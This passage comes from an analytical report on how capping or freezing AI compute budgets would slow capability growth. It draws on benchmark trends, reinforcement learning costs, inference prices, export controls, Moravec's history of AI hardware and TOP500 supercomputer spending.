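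The rule also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute does. If it slowed gradually instead, the horizon might grow at about 40% of its old rate for the first few years, doubling every 10 to 18 months. The delay for one-week tasks would then be shorter than the table implies, while the delay for one-year tasks would depend mostly on the slower rate that followed.

### Why did progress speed up in 2024?

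The time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about four, even though training compute has grown steadily since 2020. Under the rule, steady growth in compute should have kept the doubling time constant.

Progress on other measures sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For the time horizon, the lines are straight on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

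Epoch AI fits two trends to scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has arbitrary units set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores rise by 14 points a year for models with reasoning and 6 for models without it. The trends split in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. On the fitted lines, reasoning models began about 5 points above the slower trend and were about 18 points above it by June 2026, a lead of almost three years at the slower pace. The faster trend has continued since then. Extended to early September, it gives a score of about 165, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166.

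The acceleration may be narrower than these figures suggest. All three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training models for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

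For a capped developer, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. If it came mainly from reasoning being a better method, the developer keeps the benefit and can go on refining the method. If it came from developers spending more on reinforcement learning and on longer answers, a cap removes part of the cause.

The answer also determines how slow a quarter of the old pace would be. A quarter of 14 points a year is 3.5 points. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which take about 17 months on the recent trend, would take nearly six years. But if the faster trend was temporary and progress was going to return to 6 points a year anyway, a cap would reduce it to 1.5 points a year, and the same 20 points would take about 13 years, compared with a little over three years without the cap.

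### Reinforcement learning is no longer cheap

Part of the acceleration was probably temporary. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares two ways OpenAI improved its first reasoning model, o1, on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

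Developers could afford such increases in reinforcement learning because they had been spending almost nothing on it. In one of Ord's examples, a tenfold increase between o1 and its successor o3 raises the total cost of training by less than 10%, so a spending cap imposed in 2024 would have done little to prevent it.

A later cap, imposed once reinforcement learning already used a large share of training compute, would delay further gains from it. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. At that ratio, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year can reach that size in about a year. On a flat budget, with compute growing 1.49-fold a year, it takes more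 than four years. Ord estimates that the tenfold increase improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord draws his slopes from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without full labels. Slopes also vary with the training method. In one study at much smaller scales, scores rose more than twice as fast with each increase in compute under a newer method of reinforcement learning as under an older one. If OpenAI could double its slope in the same way, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would achieve what Ord expects from 10,000 times as much. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of its bill.

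The 10,000-fold figure is therefore doubtful, but the change in cost doesn't depend on it. Developers can increase reinforcement learning tenfold at little extra cost only while it uses a small share of training compute. A better method would help a developer under a spending cap get more from its training runs, but the next tenfold increase would be no cheaper.

### Paying more for each answer

Longer answers cost more money every time someone uses a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculate the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover AIME-style mathematics problems, difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified).

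They find that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once. If tokens became ten times cheaper but a slightly better score took 100 times as many, reaching a record score would cost ten times as much as before.

To find out how much progress came from higher prices, the team estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate while holding the price of the benchmark run constant. The table gives results for models that had the best score at their price when they came out.

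| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Progress at a constant price, as a share of total progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 52% |
| AIME-style problems | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 81% |

About half of the progress on the science questions came with higher prices, while most of the progress on mathematics and programming would have happened at a constant price. The team suggests that reinforcement learning helped more on those last two benchmarks without directly making answers more expensive. After about three months, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the mathematics problems matched the performance of one that had cost $1.00.

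The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. Comparing the price-adjusted trend with the trend for record-setting models alone gives 68% for GPQA-Diamond and 88–89% for the other two benchmarks. Among the seven record-setting models on GPQA-Diamond, controlling for price made no difference, probably because seven are too few to separate the effects of price and time. The programming results come from only 13 models, and their interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

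A developer that held its cost per answer constant would probably have lost between a tenth and a half of recent benchmark progress, depending on the subject. This loss overlaps with the slowdown Whitfill and colleagues calculate, because their measure of past horizon growth already includes the effect of longer answers. But their compute figures leave out what developers spend on serving customers. A cap on all compute spending would also limit how many customers a developer could serve with expensive answers. Longer answers would also make reinforcement learning more expensive, because every training attempt is an answer.

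### When a capability is possible but too expensive

METR's headline figures show the longest tasks a model can manage with almost no regard for cost, because METR lets each model keep working until more computing stops helping. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used one of METR's charts to estimate what models cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, roughly the price of a human software engineer. A two-hour task therefore cost about 25 times as much as a 45-minute one, though it was less than three times as long. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and would still fail half the time.

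In Ord's sample, models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. He calls this moderate evidence that the METR trend depends partly on spending that can't keep rising. The sample is small, and he suspects that the cost figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

High prices at launch needn't last. Epoch AI notes that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so his comparison doesn't measure how quickly their abilities became cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total price fell by about two-thirds in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

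Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in prices. He estimates how list prices across the whole market relate to capability, rather than following the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. The price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period. He couldn't establish any decline in the price per completed task, though his token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used to estimate a thirteenfold yearly fall.

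A buyer who only needs a certain level of ability can switch to the cheapest model that has it, so the faster estimates are probably a better guide to when a capability becomes affordable. But Zhu also finds that the entire price decline came from better models entering the market at similar prices, while existing models' prices barely changed. Under a cap, better models would appear less often, so capabilities would probably become cheaper more slowly.

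Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can rebuild a complex piece of software for $50,000 when the ability first appears. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 after two years. On a flat budget, chips would still get 1.49 times as cost-effective each year. If progress in algorithms for running models slowed as much as progress in those for training them, from threefold to 1.31-fold a year, the price would fall about 1.95-fold a year and take nearly seven years to reach $500. The capability would also first appear later, so buyers who couldn't pay the initial price would face both delays.

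## What happened where computing budgets stood still?

No one has measured an AI developer's progress over years on a constant budget, so estimates of a cap's effect rest on models and extrapolation. A few episodes come close enough to test those estimates. In 2024 and 2025, leading models improved quickly although their training runs grew slowly. From 1960 to 1990, academic AI researchers worked on computers that hardly got faster. In the 2010s, worldwide spending on scientific computers stayed level for several years, the closest match to a flat budget.

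### Better models without bigger training runs

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That had never happened before in the GPT series. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the run took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. To continue the pattern of earlier releases, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

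The record for the largest training run seemed to stall too. Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a year later it was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. There may well have been larger runs, since the most recent closed models have no public compute estimates.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year, about what a flat budget would have paid for. Capabilities rose anyway, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept climbing by about 14 points a year. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding and search. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks of the day, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

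Developers managed this by putting more compute into post-training. Until 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques then gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, the cost of training a model falls from $202 million ($200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training) to $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had while Anthropic's models were ahead at coding.

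OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final training runs, still rose, however, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 figure could be as high as $7 billion, depending on how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over time, but spending would still have risen. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that capability can grow for a year or two without larger final runs, but much weaker evidence about a cap, which would also have limited the experiments behind GPT-5.

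The saving was also hard to repeat, because scaling up post-training adds little compute only while it is a small part of the training run. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and it would then match pre-training compute in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also pointed out that large models may write training data for smaller ones. If GPT-5 was trained on such data, developing it took more compute than its own training run used.

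### Chinese developers under export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled, China hosts 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and the United States 75%. Chinese developers have nevertheless produced strong models with little compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took

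6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 used.

The Chinese case doesn't work as a test of a flat budget. Export controls restrict which chips a company can buy, not how much it spends, and Pilz and colleagues note that developers can use many supercomputers remotely from other countries. Chinese developers could also train on the answers of stronger models, a form of distillation, and copy methods that others had tested at great expense. Developers rarely disclose where all their training data came from, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from distillation.

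Others can also catch up using little compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities will likely be widely available within a year, because open models that run on a personal computer trail the best models by so little. A single developer under a cap could probably keep following its competitors this way, but a cap on the whole industry would leave no faster-growing leader to follow.

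### Thirty years on the same computer

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that AI had already been through a long period without growth in compute. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he argues that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Researchers kept moving to cheaper machines:

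| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Price | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | Medium-sized computer | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Military support for AI fell sharply around 1970, and laboratories made do with ageing equipment. When funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, more research groups had to share it. If the starting price of "a few million" means three million, the price of a machine fell by about 23% a year for thirty years, enough to cancel nearly all the gains from better hardware. Budgets therefore fell, at least for each machine.

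The years after 1990 are closer to a flat budget. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's chart, the cost of each machine then stopped falling, and the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Moravec describes a rapid thaw in which programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996, a theorem prover running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer settled a conjecture in algebra that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years. Moravec thought many of these successes grew from old, dismissed ideas.

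Chess is a rough control group, because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, the best programs improved from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to over 2,700, a world champion's. The number of move sequences they could examine rose ten-million-fold. If speed accounted for all the improvement, each doubling of speed added about 80 rating points. But Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas and better databases of openings and endings. Chess also suits fast computers unusually well.

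The economist Robin Hanson raised this last problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Moravec's examples of progress following hardware were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need a lot of computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, and faster computers might not have helped them. Moravec replied that they had underestimated how much computing ordinary intelligence takes. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he still thought computing power was the main constraint in practice.

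Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. Some AI laboratories did have more than 1 MIPS. They received Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors. But in 1992 Moravec never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one for his robot program, when the workstation on his desk provided 20. He calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have increased their computing power 100-fold. With the cost of computing halving every year, that is only a seven-year head start.

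Moravec's history is better evidence about compute than about progress. He gives no overall measure of AI capability for the thirty years in which he thinks the field "marked time", so its slow progress is his judgement. The power available to each program stayed constant, but the field's total computing power must have grown, because the number of machines increased greatly. That limit on each program probably matters most for methods that work only at large scale, but researchers can still try many more ideas with a thousand small computers than with one.

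### Supercomputers on level spending

Scientific computing offers better data. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. Governments pay for most of the largest machines. IDC's *HPC Server Market Delivers Record Revenues and 7.7% Growth in 2012* (2012) lists worldwide sales of servers for high-performance computing (HPC) at $11.1 billion that year. *Hyperion Research Says HPC Server Revenues Hit Record Levels in 2016* (Feldman, 2017) reports sales of $11.2 billion for 2016, a slight decline after inflation.

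Spending on systems that cost at least $500,000 was more erratic. It reached $5.6 billion in 2012, when one Japanese machine accounted for more than $500 million. It fell to $4.0 billion in 2013, according to IDC, then dipped further before returning to that level in 2016. These figures cover both private and public buyers, and include many systems too small for the list.

The machines on the list kept getting faster. Data Center Knowledge puts growth since 2013 at about 40% a year, and *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) also finds that growth slowed in 2013 but stayed exponential, at the pace of Moore's law. The combined performance of all 500 systems rose from 1.21 × 10^18 operations a second in June 2018 (TOP500, 2018) to 14.99 × 10^18 in November 2025 (Balci, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, 2026), which is again 40% a year. Spending may have risen in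 this later period, however, since analysts expected server sales to grow by 7.8% a year after 2016.

When spending stayed level, computing power grew about as fast as the long-run price-performance of AI chips. The match is partly luck, because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers use numbers with far fewer bits. But it supports the prediction that compute keeps growing exponentially after spending levels off.

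### Did money or chips slow the TOP500?

Growth of 40% a year was a large drop from the list's earlier pace. The editors' own analysis, *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), dates the first slowdown to 2008, when it appeared among the slowest systems on the list. They looked at new systems without graphics chips or other special processors, and separated the number of processors from the speed of each:

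| Yearly growth | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors per system | 1.29× | 1.07× |
| Speed per processor | 1.45× | 1.45× |
| Performance of the slowest system on the list | 1.91× | 1.55× |

On a logarithmic scale, slower growth in the number of processors explains about 90% of the slowdown. The number of processors a centre can buy is its budget divided by the cost of each processor, including memory, networking and power. Its growth could therefore have slowed because budgets were limited or because processors stopped getting cheaper.

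Erich Strohmaier, the first author, later attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling (The Next Platform, 2019). Transistors used to need less power as they shrank, so designers could raise a chip's clock speed without overheating it. That stopped working between about 2005 and 2007, and designers added more cores instead, which many programs can't use as efficiently. Companies, which own most of the slower systems on the list, responded by delaying purchases or buying smaller machines. Government centres had fairly stable annual budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought bigger machines. Those bigger machines kept the list's total on its old trend until 2013.

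The prices of leading machines suggest that budgets played a larger role in the slowdown. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* lists ASCI Red at $72 million in 1997, and Roadrunner and Jaguar, two of the leading machines of 2008, at $140 million and $215 million, all in 2023 dollars. That is growth of 6% to 10% a year. If budgets across the whole list grew at that rate until 2008 and then stopped growing, the end of that growth would explain roughly 30% to 50% of the slowdown. If annual budgets were stable all along, as Strohmaier says of government centres, budgets would explain none of the slowdown.

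Most of the slowdown therefore probably came from computing getting cheaper more slowly. But three machines are weak evidence about budgets, and there are other possible causes. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) finds "no definitive cause" and points to electricity. The highest power draw of any system had risen about ninefold in ten years, and a centre that reaches its building's power limit can't add servers even if it can afford them. *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, from The Next Platform, suggests that some buyers delayed spending while they waited for a promised new class of machine. According to *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025), Strohmaier said in November 2025 that there was still no proof of what caused the slowdown.

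The list has also become less complete. Lockwood notes that China had stopped submitting systems and that AI companies and cloud providers had hardly ever submitted any. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists a Chinese system, LineShine, in first place in June 2026, so the gap in coverage may be closing. Missing machines make the list's growth look slower than it was, but they can't easily explain the break in 2008, which appeared at the bottom of the list.

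Lockwood also describes a disadvantage for buyers whose budgets stay level while others' soar. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were scarce on the 2025 list, and he thinks this is because cloud companies' orders came first. A single developer under a cap would benefit from chip research that its competitors paid for, but it might have to wait longer for the chips. Such buyers can fall behind quickly. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the leading public-sector AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 2.7-fold in industry. Over six years, that difference compounds to an eightfold gap.

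The list measures computing power, not how much more scientists achieved with it. Better methods can matter more than faster machines. The 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing went to a system that predicts a tsunami after an earthquake. The original calculation would have taken ten years on a computer doing 10^18 operations a second. The team did most of the work in advance, in 621 separate calculations that each used 512 Nvidia A100 chips for about an hour, so the final prediction takes less than 0.2 seconds. Even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout, the advance work would take less than 1/10,000 as many operations as the original calculation. This system exploits the structure of one problem, so it isn't evidence of a typical rate of improvement, but the saving didn't depend on a larger machine.

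### Flat budgets and falling budgets

Comparing the yearly growth rates separates a budget that stops growing from one that shrinks:

| Episode | Spending | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research, 1960–1990 | fell about 23% a year per machine | almost constant per program |
| AI research, 1990–2000 | level per machine | 2× a year per program |
| Scientific computing, 2012–2016 | level in total | about 1.4× a year |
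| Leading AI models, 2023–2025 | rising | under 1.55× a year per training run |

In both episodes with level spending, compute kept growing exponentially, at a rate that depended on how fast hardware was improving. It stalled only when spending per machine fell for decades. For compute to stall today, spending would have to fall even faster, by about 29% a year if price-performance grows 40% a year. The evidence on capability is weaker. AI research revived when compute per program began to grow again, but the number of researchers and the stock of ideas were growing too. Models improved quickly from 2023 to 2025 while training runs grew slowly, but budgets for experiments were rising.

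Moravec's history also shows how the compute behind each AI project could stall without a fall in total spending. AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS partly because more and more groups shared the available money. With flat total spending and price-performance growing 40% a year, compute per project would stop growing if the number of projects also grew 40% a year. AI companies could avoid that by merging or by concentrating their money on a few large models, as leading developers do now. A cap on each company's spending would make the stall harder to avoid than a cap on the industry's total, because no company could take over the budget of one that gave up.
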